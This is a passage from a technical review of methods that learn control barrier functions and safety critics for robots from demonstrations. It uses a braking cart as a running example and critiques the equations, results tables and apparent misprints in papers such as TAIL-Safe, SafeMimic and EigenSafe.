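The gap alone would not work as a barrier function. If h = g, then ḣ = −v regardless of braking. At 0.3 m and full speed, the condition with α = 2 requires a speed of at most 0.6 m/s, and no braking command can achieve that instantly. A function can therefore correctly separate touching the wall from not touching it and still fail as a barrier.

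### Learning a barrier from safe runs

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn h from recorded states and actions. They draw a ball of radius ε around each recorded state and take the union of the balls as the familiar region. Then they sample points from a thin layer just outside this region and treat them as unsafe, although nobody has observed anything bad there. The learned h has to meet three requirements:

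- It is at least γ_safe at the recorded states, except for some near the edge, where h needs room to fall.
- It is at most −γ_unsafe at the sampled points in the layer.
- At each recorded state, the expert's own action satisfies the barrier condition with γ_dyn to spare.

Checking the last requirement takes a model of how the robot moves, which the method assumes the builder has.

These requirements cover only a finite number of points. To extend them to the states in between, Robey and colleagues limit how steeply h can change. In their first experiment, h was at most −0.3 at the sampled unsafe points, and no point in the layer was more than 0.033 from a sample. If the slope of h stays below 9, h stays negative throughout the layer. Similar limits apply to the other two requirements. When all of them hold, h is a valid barrier function on the familiar region.

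The builder also has to choose ε small enough that no ball overlaps the failure set. The cart's closest stop was 0.2 m from the wall, so ε must be below 0.2 m. The builder can't work out this limit from the recordings unless somebody has measured where the wall is.

That first experiment also shows that the method can exclude safe points. The true safe set was every point in the plane with both coordinates at most 1. The demonstrations circled the origin at a radius of about 0.3, and the learned safe set was a ring from about 0.23 to 0.40. It excluded the centre, which is safe. Robey and colleagues remedy this by placing no artificial unsafe points in an area that the robot can leave only by passing through the learned set, but the builder then has to know that the area is safe.

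In a second experiment, two simulated aircraft had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. Robey and colleagues learned one barrier from an automatic controller and another from people steering the aircraft in a web-based simulator. Both barriers kept the aircraft apart from every starting position tested, including head-on approaches that would otherwise have ended in a collision. However, the unsafe samples came from all states in which the aircraft were less than 0.55 units apart, so they revealed the minimum distance almost exactly. The experiment is therefore evidence that a network can learn a usable barrier, but not that it can do so from safe runs alone.

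Robey and colleagues recommend that experts demonstrate how to move away from the unsafe set. The cart's recordings are poor examples of this. The driver who brakes last is still cruising at 0.71 m, so the action recorded there moves the cart straight towards the edge of the data. Even full braking only stops the reserve from shrinking.

### The amount of data

The guarantee requires recorded states throughout the familiar region. If the region is r wide in each of d dimensions, covering it at a spacing of ε takes on the order of (r/ε)^d samples. Dividing each dimension into ten cells of width ε gives 100 cells in two dimensions and ten million in seven. At 20 recordings per second, visiting ten million cells would take 139 hours even if every recording reached a new one. A seven-joint arm has 14 dimensions once the state includes joint speeds, and the same calculation gives almost 160,000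 years.

Robey and colleagues reply that demonstrations concentrate on the small part of the state space that matters for the task, so only that part needs to be covered. This is fair, but the guarantee then applies only to that part.

The edge of the region is a separate problem because it takes up a larger share of the region as the number of dimensions grows. On a grid with ten cells per side, 36 per cent of the cells lie on the outside in two dimensions and 79 per cent in seven. If a method samples a layer around the data, or treats the outermost data as less reliable, most of the effort in high dimensions therefore goes into handling the edge.

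### Camera images

The first version of the method needs the exact state. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) extend it to robots that observe the world through sensors such as cameras. They assume a model that estimates the state from an image, an approximate model of the robot's motion, and a known bound on the error of each. The barrier condition then has to hold for every state and every motion that these bounds allow. They tested the approach with colour camera images in a driving simulator.

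Because the cart's position estimate can be off by 0.1 m, a barrier that must keep the true gap at or above 0.7 m has to keep the estimated gap at or above 0.8 m.

The assumptions are much harder to meet for images than for positions. Each image has to determine the state uniquely, so no two places can look the same to the camera. The error bound also has to hold for every image the robot could receive. Measuring the error on images from the demonstrations doesn't show how large it is in fog or with a dirty lens.

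### Other ways to choose the unsafe examples

Later methods mostly keep the barrier condition and change which states count as unsafe. Yang and Sibai (2025) compare several of them in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. They describe Lindemann and colleagues' method as labelling the outermost recorded states unsafe, which avoids sampling new points but rules out some states that the expert visited safely.

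In-distribution barrier functions, which Castañeda and colleagues proposed in 2023, use unlikely actions instead. According to Yang and Sibai, the method first clones the expert, then picks actions that the clone would rarely take in each recorded state, simulates them and labels the resulting states unsafe. On the cart, failing to brake at 0.7 m is unlikely and leads to a state that may be unsafe. Braking hard 3 m from the wall is just as unlikely, but it leaves the cart moving slowly and far from danger. The method labels both resulting states unsafe. When the recordings lie close together, a simulated state can also land next to a recorded one, so nearly identical states get opposite labels.

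Yang and Sibai's own method gets its labels from inverse constraint learning. It needs a model of the robot's motion and a reference controller, which performs the task but ignores safety. The method uses this controller in place of the task reward, then labels new simulated runs with the inferred constraint and trains the barrier on them.

The table gives collision and success rates in simulation, in per cent, when each barrier corrected the reference controller's actions. The last column is for a barrier trained on the true labels.

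| Robot | Edge of the data unsafe | Inferred labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at constant speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

On the point robot, the edge-of-data barrier prevented every collision, but it also stopped the robot from reaching its goal nine times out of ten. On the car and the quadrotor, the same kind of barrier failed both to prevent collisions and to let the robots reach their goals. The quadrotor's demonstrations are probably far too sparse for any guarantee to apply, since 60 runs of at most 300 steps give no more than 18,000 states in a six-dimensional space. The in-distribution barrier did little better on the quadrotor, with collisions in 65.7 per cent of runs.

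Inferred labels were clearly better in these tests, but the tests suited them because automatic controllers with a safety barrier produced the demonstrations. Human drivers leave the reference path out of habit as well as for safety, and Yang and Sibai acknowledge that the learned constraint then forbids too much. Their method also depends heavily on the threshold above which a state counts as unsafe, which they set between 0.3 and 0.6 for different robots. They suggest trying several thresholds and keeping the one that performs best on validation data. If performance includes collisions, the method needs safety labels after all, because someone has to know what counts as a collision.

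### Learning the barrier during imitation

*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (July 2026) drops both the expert's actions and the safety labels. In adversarial imitation, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, while the learner tries to make the two indistinguishable. Here the discriminator's score for a step from state s to state s′ is

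h(s′) − h(s) + α h(s)

A step meets the discrete-time barrier condition if its score is at least zero. Training pushes the barrier function h above zero on the expert's states and below zero on the learner's. Every state the learner visits therefore counts as unsafe at first, including harmless ones, and only overlap with the expert's states corrects this.

The method did well on a small real race car. The expert data were positions recorded in an empty room, and the learner trained in a simulator with randomly placed obstacles. Each version then drove five trials in each of four obstacle layouts.

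| Version | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Learned policy with barrier | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Planner | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Planner with barrier | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The planner uses a model of the car to plan ahead, while the learned policy reacts directly to the car's position and the map. Only the planner was both safe and successful often enough to be useful. Twenty trials without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

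The barrier had help in recognising obstacles. Its input was the car's position and whether a map from a motion-capture system showed an obstacle directly beneath the car. The expert data came from an empty room, so an occupied cell could appear only in the learner's runs and was easy to identify as bad. In the separate simulated tests, a collision penalty had taught the experts to avoid walls. The barrier would get no such signal from a hazard missing from the map, like a fragile object or a slippery floor. Its input also leaves out speed, so it cannot represent a stopping distance, and the planner or the policy has to account for that.

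### Keeping the goal visible and recognisable

Ahmed and colleagues build the familiar region for policies that work from camera images, without a model of the robot's motion. Safety in their sense means task success. They define h for each position and orientation of the robot's hand as the product of two scores, visibility and recognisability, and compute it as follows:

1. Shift and rotate the hand positions from the demonstrations to get candidates nearby.
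2. Score how visible the goal is from each candidate. The score is 1 if the goal is in the centre of the camera image, falls towards the edges and is 0 outside the image.
3. Render the view from each candidate using a 3D model of the scene built from the demonstration images.
4. Pass the rendered view through the policy's own vision network, measure the distance D between the resulting features and those of the demonstrations, and score recognisability as exp(−D²/2).

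Another filter removes candidates that are too low over the table, too close to or too far from the goal, or tilted more than in the demonstrations.

While the robot runs, a recovery controller changes the policy's action as little as it can to keep the hand inside the region. This approach is justified by a theorem Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. Roughly, a robot can stay in a region if, at every point on the edge, it can move inwards or along the edge. Ahmed and colleagues assume full actuation, meaning the robot can follow any unobstructed straight path to the goal, so it can always move inwards. They also assume that no obstacle blocks the view of the goal unless it did so in the demonstrations. Full actuation is a reasonable assumption for a slow arm, but it fails for the cart, which cannot reverse direction while moving at 1 m/s.

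The recovery controller's printed constraint appears to have the wrong sign. For a robot that moves exactly as commanded, ḣ equals ∇h·u, where the gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest. The standard condition is therefore ∇h·u ≥ −αh, but the paper has ∇h·u ≤ αh in the text and the algorithm. With h = 0.1 and α = 1, h can fall by at most 0.1 per second and rise freely under the standard condition, whereas under the printed one it can fall at any rate and only its rise is limited. At the edge of the region, where h = 0, the robot could not move back inside, which contradicts the paper's requirement that h increase there. Adding a minus sign in front of the gradient would fix the constraint. This is probably a misprint, since the reported runs stayed inside the region, but implementations should use the standard condition.

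Two other formulas need changes. The printed safe set is h ≥ 0, but h is a product of two scores between 0 and 1, so it is never negative and the set excludes nothing. The builder has to subtract a threshold, for which the paper gives no value. The recognisability score also needs rescaling. It uses 512 features and divides out their spread across the demonstration images, so D² averages 512 over those images. An average demonstration image would then score exp(−256), practically zero, when it should score close to 1.

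The experiments used two policies, Diffusion Policy and a variant called Crossway Diffusion Policy. In simulation, the task was to lift an object. On a real Franka arm, it was to pick up a piece of candy and put it in a bin, with 40 demonstrations for a clean table and 45 for a cluttered one. The results table gives success rates without and with the recovery controller, from the largest batch of runs in each case.

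| Task | Diffusion Policy | Crossway Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, clean | 68% → 99% | 92% → 100% |
| Simulated, cluttered | 80% → 92% | 50% → 79% |
| Real arm, clean | 70% → 85% | 60% → 87% |
| Real arm, cluttered | 68% → 86% | 59% → 84% |

The controller also helped when Ahmed and colleagues combined new starting positions, pushes during the run and unfamiliar objects. On the real arm, success under these conditions rose from 45 to 83 per cent for Diffusion Policy and from 42 to 84 per cent for the variant.

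The gains are large and consistent, so it is believable that keeping a camera-based policy near its demonstrations improves its performance. The exact figures are less reliable. In the clean simulation, Diffusion Policy without the controller succeeded in 40 per cent of one set of 60 runs and 70 per cent of another set of 100, a difference too large to be chance. The text and the results table also give different numbers of runs for the real arm.

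The word "guarantee" is harder to defend. The formal definition implies that any run staying in the region reaches the goal, yet the real arm failed about one time in seven. Ahmed and colleagues also use the unassisted policy's best success rate as their reference for what the policy can attain, but the controller exceeds that rate. The results cover only success, so they don't show whether the arm hit anything on the way.

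### When near and safe come apart

A barrier learned from the cart's recordings has its edge at about 0.7 m, where the full-speed data end, instead of at 0.5 m. The barrier condition adds further caution by slowing the cart before it reaches that edge. With α = 2, the cart would have to start braking at 1.2 m, earlier than any demonstrator did. A builder can delay the braking by raising α, but can move the edge only with new demonstrations or knowledge of the brakes.

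A single careless run can move the edge of the familiar region. Suppose one driver braked at 0.55 m and stopped just short of the wall. The region now extends to 0.55 m, which leaves 0.05 m in reserve, but the delay and position error from the earlier example use up 0.3 m. Because the least careful demonstrator sets the edge, the lowest values in the margin audit matter far more here than the average. If the demonstrations include damage, as some recorded by Balaji and colleagues do, the barrier marks the damaging states as safe.

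A new hazard can also arise in a state that resembles the demonstrations. The loaded cart needs 1.0 m to stop, so at full speed with a 0.8 m gap, it can no longer avoid a crash. That state appears in many recordings, and the barrier is positive there because neither the gap nor the speed reveals the load. Ahmed and colleagues define their region only by the hand's position and orientation, and the camera is mounted on the hand. A box placed next to the arm's elbow might not change the image, so h would stay high while the elbow hit the box.

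More demonstrations do not solve this problem if the recorded state lacks the quantity that makes the situation dangerous. The builder has to add that quantity to the state, for example by measuring the load. With ten cells per dimension, the added dimension multiplies the number of cells to cover by ten.

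## Learning a safety critic that predicts failure

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how badly things will go later if the robot takes a given action in a given state. It predicts danger directly, whereas a barrier built around the demonstrations measures how unfamiliar a state is and uses that as a proxy for danger. To learn this, a critic normally needs examples of things going wrong, and good demonstrations contain none.

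### Two kinds of critic

A probability critic estimates the chance that the robot will fail, giving later failures less weight. Training moves its output towards

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the current step violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is a discount factor below 1. A step that violates the constraint scores 1, and any other step scores γ times the average score of the next step.

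A margin critic estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on, the quantity that SAFE-GIL computes from a motion model to choose its disturbances. Like SAFE-GIL, it needs a margin function l(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, that turns negative inside the failure set. Without discounting, its update is

Q(s, a) = min{ l(s), max Q(s′, a′) }

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The minimum keeps the worst moment of a run, whereas in a sum of rewards a long safe stretch could make up for a crash. The maximum assumes that the robot does its best after the current action, so the states in which every action scores below zero form the inevitable-failure set.

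If l is the cart's gap g to the wall, the critic has to learn g − v²/(2a) from experience, the same formula that served as a barrier function in the previous section. At full speed and a gap of 0.8 m, a step of full braking keeps the value at 0.3 m, while another 0.05 s at full speed lowers it to 0.25 m. At full speed and a gap of 0.5 m, the value is zero for braking and −0.05 m for continuing at full speed.

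### How discounting hides distant danger

Discounting makes training converge to a single answer, but it also gives distant failures low scores, even when they are certain. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a failure is certain on the sixth step, counting the current step as the first. The probability critic's correct score is then 0.9⁵, or 0.59. For a certain failure on the 21st step, it is only 0.12. If the builder treats scores of 0.3 and above as dangerous, the critic can flag a failure no further away than the 12th step.

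At 20 steps per second, 12 steps last 0.6 s, but the cart needs a full second to stop from full speed. If the critic's score is based on full braking from the current step onwards, it reaches 0.3 only when the gap falls to about 0.42 m, after the crash became unavoidable at 0.5 m.

Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would extend the warning to 29 steps, but it would also flag an action with a 5 per cent chance of immediate failure, because the score combines how likely a failure is with how soon it comes. Raising γ to 0.99 works better, since a threshold of 0.3 then gives 120 steps of warning, though training converges more slowly.

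Margin critics have a similar problem. In 2019 Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced a discounted update that many later methods use:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max Q(s′, a′) }

It mixes some of the current margin into the score at every step, so a comfortable present partly hides a bad future. For the cart at full speed, a perfectly trained critic with γ = 0.9 would put the boundary at a gap of 0.26 m instead of 0.5 m. With γ = 0.99 it would be at 0.47 m. (This assumes 20 steps per second and a gap that counts as negative beyond the wall.)

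### Why safe data cannot train a critic

Suppose the builder trains a probability critic on successful demonstrations only, so that c is 0 at every recorded step. Training minimises the sum of

(Q(s, a) − [c + (1 − c) γ Q(s′, a′)])²

over the recorded steps. A critic that outputs 0 everywhere makes every target 0 + γ × 0 = 0, which matches its output exactly. The loss is zero, and a sum of squares can't be lower than that. "No danger anywhere" is therefore a perfect fit, however many safe demonstrations the builder adds.

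The same happens to a margin critic if it learns its margin from labels. When every step is labelled "safe", a margin of 1 everywhere fits the labels, and Q = 1 everywhere satisfies the update. A critic could also output 0 on the recorded steps and 1 on all others. Safe demonstrations leave any safety boundary ambiguous in this way.

A known margin function helps because even a safe recording then shows the gap shrinking from 0.8 to 0.3 m. But the recordings still don't include the cart moving at full speed with a gap of 0.4 m, so the critic has to extrapolate to that case unless the builder has a model of the cart's motion.

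The failures have to come from somewhere, and the methods differ mainly in their source:

- The robot fails during practice.
- A simulated robot fails instead.
- People record some real failures, and a learned model imagines others.
- The method counts unfamiliar predictions as failures.
- A model trained on other data judges which situations look dangerous.

### Early critics learned from the robot's own failures

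Three papers from late 2020 shaped the use of safety critics in reinforcement learning. In Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), Krishnan Srinivasan and colleagues first let the robot practise where failures were acceptable and used the results to train a critic to estimate the probability of failure. The critic then ruled out risky actions while the robot learned a new task.

Recovery RL, by Brijen Thananjeyan, Ashwin Balakrishna and colleagues, began with recordings that included constraint violations. It added a separate recovery policy that took over when the predicted risk was too high. Conservative Safety Critics, by Homanga Bharadhwaj and colleagues, trained the critic to overestimate the chance of failure, which made exploration more cautious. The critic still learned from failures during exploration.

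### Failures in simulated homes

*SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) confines the failures to a simulator. Its mobile robot extracts the motion from one video of a person doing a household task, then tries variations until one works for its own body. At each step, it samples actions close to the person's motion and carries out the one with the lowest predicted risk. If every candidate is predicted to be unsafe, the robot reverses its last action and tries something else.

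Six critics estimate the risk, one each for arm collisions, base collisions, joint limits, excessive force, losing a grasp and dropping an object. The robot uses the highest score. Bahety and colleagues trained the critics on random and deliberately disturbed motions in varied simulated scenes. The critics receive 3D points instead of colour images, because simulated points resemble real points more closely than simulated images resemble real images.

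The printed equation for these critics looks only one step ahead:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) E[I(s′)]

Here I is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. A recursive critic would have Q(s′, a′) in place of I(s′). The paper builds on SQRL, whose update is recursive, so the equation may be a simplification. When the cart is moving at full speed, a one-step critic would give its first warning 5 cm from the wall. A slow arm that can stop after any action needs much less warning than the cart.

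In tests on seven real tasks, a person watched the robot and counted unsafe actions. Without critics, 13.4 per cent of actions were unsafe when the robot copied human motion directly, and 14.2 per cent when it explored. Critics cut these rates to 0.5 and 0.6 per cent, a reduction of about 96 per cent, but 500 exploratory actions would still include around three unsafe ones.

Policies that Bahety and colleagues trained by imitation on the same simulated data took unsafe actions 9.5 to 10.8 per cent of the time. A modest set of noisy simulations was evidently enough to teach the robot what to avoid, but not how to do the task. But the critics cover only the failure types that somebody listed in advance, and the simulated scenes have to resemble the real ones. Some failures, such as dropping a glass, also can't be undone by reversing the action.

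### Failures in a copy of the workspace

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, simulate the workspace where the robot will operate. Their critic learns from runs in which the policy fails. They also worked on the previous section's barrier, which keeps the goal visible and recognisable, but that barrier needed no failed runs.

They first build a digital twin of the workspace from 100 photographs using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs and can render it from new viewpoints. This takes about 20 minutes. They then run the trained policy in the twin about 500 times per task, moving the object by up to 5 cm, rotating it by up to 30°, adding noise and sometimes pushing the robot towards the edge of its safe region. About 40 per cent of the runs fail.

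Each step has three proxy scores. Visibility and recognisability work much as they do in the earlier barrier, and graspability is high when the action would bring the hand close to a good grasping pose.

A small network called WeightNet combines them into

h(s, a) = w₁ × visibility + w₂ × recognisability + w₃ × graspability − τ

where τ is a learned threshold. The weights change during the task because the hand inevitably blocks the view as it closes on the object. Visibility counts most during the approach, and graspability counts most near contact. WeightNet learns the weights from whether each run succeeded.

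With equal weights, h recognised none of the 152 successful runs as safe. With learned weights, it recognised all 152 as safe and 116 of the 118 failed runs as unsafe. WeightNet appears to have been trained on these same 270 runs, so the result is weak evidence of how h would perform on new ones.

The critic's update carries the lowest score backwards through the run:

Q(s_t, a_t) = min{ h(s_t, a_t), γ Q(s_{t+1}, π(s_{t+1})) }

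π(s_{t+1}) is the action the policy would take next, not the best available action. The discount factor γ is 0.99. Multiplying a negative score by γ moves it closer to zero but keeps it negative, so a failure 100 steps ahead still gives a score of −0.37.

The training target for the last step of each run is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and the targets for earlier steps are computed backwards from it. Every step of a failed run therefore gets a negative target, including steps before anything had gone wrong. Where successful and failed runs pass through similar states, the critic learns a value in between. Nobody has to label individual steps, but the critic does use the outcome of each simulated run as a label.

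When Q falls below zero, a recovery controller adjusts the policy's action in small steps in the direction that raises Q fastest. This works only if Q changes noticeably with the action. Ahmed and Begum therefore limit how steeply Q can change and add a training term that penalises it for exceeding

1 − α‖a − a*‖

Here a* is the recorded action from a successful run and α is a positive constant. This cap forms a hill around each successful action. Without the limit or the hill, recovery succeeded from 20 per cent of 200 unsafe states. The limit alone raised this to 35 per cent, and adding the hill raised it to 100 per cent. Like the barriers in the previous section, the hill uses distance from recorded actions as evidence, so recovery partly means returning to an action that worked before.

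The critic made a large difference on both tasks, picking a piece of candy and moving it to a bowl.

| Test | Runs per condition | Policy alone | With recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, picking | 200 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Simulated, moving to bowl | 200 | 23.3% | 100% |
| Real arm, picking | 50 | 25.0% | 100% |
| Real arm, moving to bowl | 50 | 20.0% | 100% |

Fifty successes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The effect is far too large to be chance, but some of the reported figures can't be right. For example, 25.0 per cent of 50 runs would be twelve and a half runs. The average warning time is 410 ms in the main text but 23 ms in an appendix. The robot acts every 50 ms, so a warning of 23 ms would come too late for even one corrected action.

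Ahmed and Begum also compared the critic with simpler detectors. Disagreement between five separately trained copies of the policy predicted failure barely better than chance, because the copies tended to produce the same wrong action. A classifier similar to a barrier function detected unsafe states almost as well as the critic. But its output was nearly flat in most of the unsafe region, so following its gradient rescued only 6.9 per cent of actions. Ahmed and Begum appear to have used their own critic to determine whether a rescue succeeded, which favours their method.

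They claim safety only for objects within 5 cm and 30° of their usual pose, in light that keeps the object visible. The critic's predictions become unreliable beyond that range. Even within it, the twin can miss failures involving contact, because it models the robot's motion but not friction or force. It predicted success for 8 per cent of the grasps that failed in reality.

"Safe" again means that the robot completes the task. None of the three scores measures force or the distance to other objects, so a run counts as safe even if the arm scrapes the bowl before delivering the candy. Ahmed and Begum note that a builder can add criteria to h.

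### Failures in a learned model's imagination

Some hazards, such as candy sliding out of a crumpled bag, are hard to simulate. For these, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the simulator with a world model, a network that learns from recordings to predict what happens next.

An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and a transition model predicts the next z for any action. People label recorded images as showing a failure or not, and a classifier l(z) learns to output negative values for failures. The method then trains a margin critic with the discounted update above, using steps predicted by the transition model instead of real ones. In the driving test, each predicted run lasted only 25 steps because prediction errors build up.

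A person only has to recognise states where failure has already happened (the failure set). From these labels, the critic estimates the states where failure has become unavoidable (the inevitable-failure set). In a simulated test, a robot knocked over two blocks. The classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the critic's score turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

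The quality of the world model limits how well the extension works. In the driving test, a filter working from images kept a simulated car safe for 240 of 250 difficult starting states, compared with 246 for a filter given the car's exact position. When the training recordings contained no right turns, the critic classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could have prevented a collision.

Nakamura and colleagues also compared the two kinds of critic, using the same world model and failure classifier for both. A robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The table gives the results of 50 runs.

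| Critic | Safe success | Block toppled | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Probability (SQRL), threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Probability (SQRL), threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Margin | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The margin critic did best, but with 50 runs the difference between toppling rates of 20 and 28 per cent could be chance. There is stronger evidence that the probability critic depended strongly on its threshold. The table has only one threshold for the margin critic, so it doesn't show whether that critic is less sensitive to the choice of threshold.

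The real-world test used an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories, of which 1,000 were random motions, 150 were grasps without a spill and 150 spilled candy on the table. They then trained a deliberately unsafe policy on 100 demonstrations that grasped the bag by its closed end. These demonstrations spilled nothing because the opening was sealed from the inside. With an unsealed bag, the policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced this to four runs, three of which spilled a single Skittle. A better policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

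The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of classic and peanut M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the vision network recognised these as similar bags, while the transition model predicted that they would move like a Skittles bag.

### Counting unfamiliar predictions as failures

A world model can also wrongly predict that a robot will escape danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) trained a world model on data from a simulated car that had never entered a certain dangerous zone. Given actions that would drive the car into the zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A critic trained on such predictions learns to rate entering the zone as safe.

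Their remedy is to count unreliable predictions as failures. Several networks, five or ten in the experiments, each predict the next latent state and how noisy it will be. The method measures how much they disagree beyond that noise, which gives an uncertainty u. The margin then becomes

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if u exceeds ε. The critic's update stays the same, so the robot also learns to avoid states from which it can't help drifting into the unknown.

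Seo and colleagues set ε using recordings that they kept out of training. For the car, they find the 95th percentile of the uncertainties in each recording, then choose ε so that about 95 per cent of these percentiles fall below it. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not bound the chance of missing a danger, because the recordings do not include the unseen dangers.

They tested the idea on small datasets in which a car had to avoid a round obstacle. The data were 1,000 expert runs that never entered the inevitable-failure set, plus a varying number of random runs. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the critic's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states. A critic that always gives the same answer scores 0.50.

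| Random runs added | Failure states in the data | Known failures only | Unfamiliar counted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With no failures in the data, the plain critic did no better than always giving the same answer, as expected from the argument above. Adding ten random runs closed much of the gap. With 500 or more runs, counting unfamiliar predictions as failures made no difference. The plain critic's performance dipped at 100 runs, which suggests that individual figures are noisy.

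A harder simulated task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| What the filter treats as failure | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Anything unlike successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% |

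The filter in the third row learned from 1,500 successful runs and no failures, yet it did about as well as the one that learned only from known failures. A filter that learned from both was clearly safer, but it intervened on 38 per cent of steps.

The results were more mixed when the robot followed a policy cloned from 200 safe demonstrations. That policy failed in 44 per cent of runs on its own and in 51 per cent with the known-failures filter, which sometimes replaced its actions with worse ones. The combined filter reduced failures to 15 per cent but left 28 per cent of runs unfinished.

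On a real arm playing Jenga, they replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower still fell in 82 per cent of replays with the known-failures filter and in 8 per cent with the combined one. Replaying known failures tests whether the filter intervenes early enough, but not how much it would hinder a policy trying to finish the game.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity doesn't make a prediction correct. Their method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it or its cameras.

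### A critic tied to the probability of staying safe

A discounted score is not a true probability, and a margin doesn't say how likely a failure is. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *EigenSafe*, start from the probability Z_t(s) that a robot following a given policy from state s is still safe after t steps. It obeys

Z_{t+1}(s) = E[Z_t(s′)]

with Z equal to zero after any failure. Letting t grow without limit isn't useful, because a robot with even a small chance of failing at every step will eventually fail from any starting state.

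But the probabilities fall towards zero in a regular way. The same averaging operation applies at every step, and under mild conditions repeating it many times gives, up to a constant factor,

Z_t(s) ≈ φ(s) λ^t

In the long run, each step multiplies the safety probability by λ, the operation's dominant eigenvalue, so λ measures the safety of the policy as a whole. If λ is 0.999 and the robot takes 20 steps per second, λ^t falls to 0.30 after a minute. The matching eigenfunction, φ, gives the relative safety of each state. In a small grid example from Jang and colleagues, φ is 1.000 in the safest cell and 0.286 in one of the most dangerous, so long-run survival is 3.5 times as likely from the safest cell as from the dangerous one.

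A version of φ that also takes the action as input lets a robot choose the safest of several proposed actions. The method learns λ and φ from recorded runs, without a model of the robot's motion. Jang and colleagues report that the method made imitation-learned policies safer on a real robot arm preparing food.

The approximation describes long-run behaviour and can be wrong about the next few steps, which matter most when a robot is near an obstacle. The method also needs recorded failures. If no run in the data ends in failure, λ = 1 and a constant φ fit the data perfectly, which would mean that the policy never fails.

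### When the critic receives a margin

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses the same discounted margin update, but its critic receives a margin for every image instead of inferring danger from failures. A vision-language model, used without further training, estimates this margin by rating each image from 0 to 1 on five questions. For navigation, these are how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is touching it, whether the robot is heading towards it, how much room there is to manoeuvre and how much of the obstacle is hidden.

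The weighted ratings add up to a severity ρ between 0 and 19. The method converts this to a margin −(aρ + b) and fits a and b to one label per run indicating whether anything unsafe happened.

The vision-language model adds knowledge of danger that isn't in the robot's data. It can rate an image of a robot 10 cm from a wall as dangerous even if the robot never touched the wall in any run. But the run labels determine where the margin crosses zero. If every run were safe, the best fit would again be that nothing is dangerous. Each run's label also applies to all of its images, so harmless early images from an unsafe run count as unsafe during the fit.

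Tayal and Nambi use the critic to fine-tune vision-language-action models. When the critic predicts a safe future, training improves only task reward; otherwise, it changes the action only to raise the predicted margin. The finished policy runs without a filter. Across five navigation and manipulation environments, this reduced the total safety cost by 57 per cent on average compared with SafeVLA, a method that penalises expected cost throughout training. The average success rate rose by 13 percentage points.

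### How critics go wrong

A critic's errors do the most harm on actions that the data don't cover, because the update and the controller both select the action with the highest score. Suppose ten unseen actions are equally good, and the critic's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. On average, the critic will overestimate the safety of the highest-scoring action by about 0.15 m. The update then passes this error back to earlier states.

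Offline learning methods often lower the scores of unseen actions during training as a precaution. Seo and colleagues tried two versions of this on the block-pulling task. The robot failed in 33 per cent of runs with one and 41 per cent with the other, compared with 30 per cent with the plain critic and 41 per cent with no filter. Lowering the scores also shifts where they cross zero, so zero no longer marks the edge of the safe set.

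Simulator errors cause errors in the critic even where data are plentiful. If the real cart's brakes are weaker than the simulated ones, more simulated runs only reinforce the critic's underestimate of the stopping distance.

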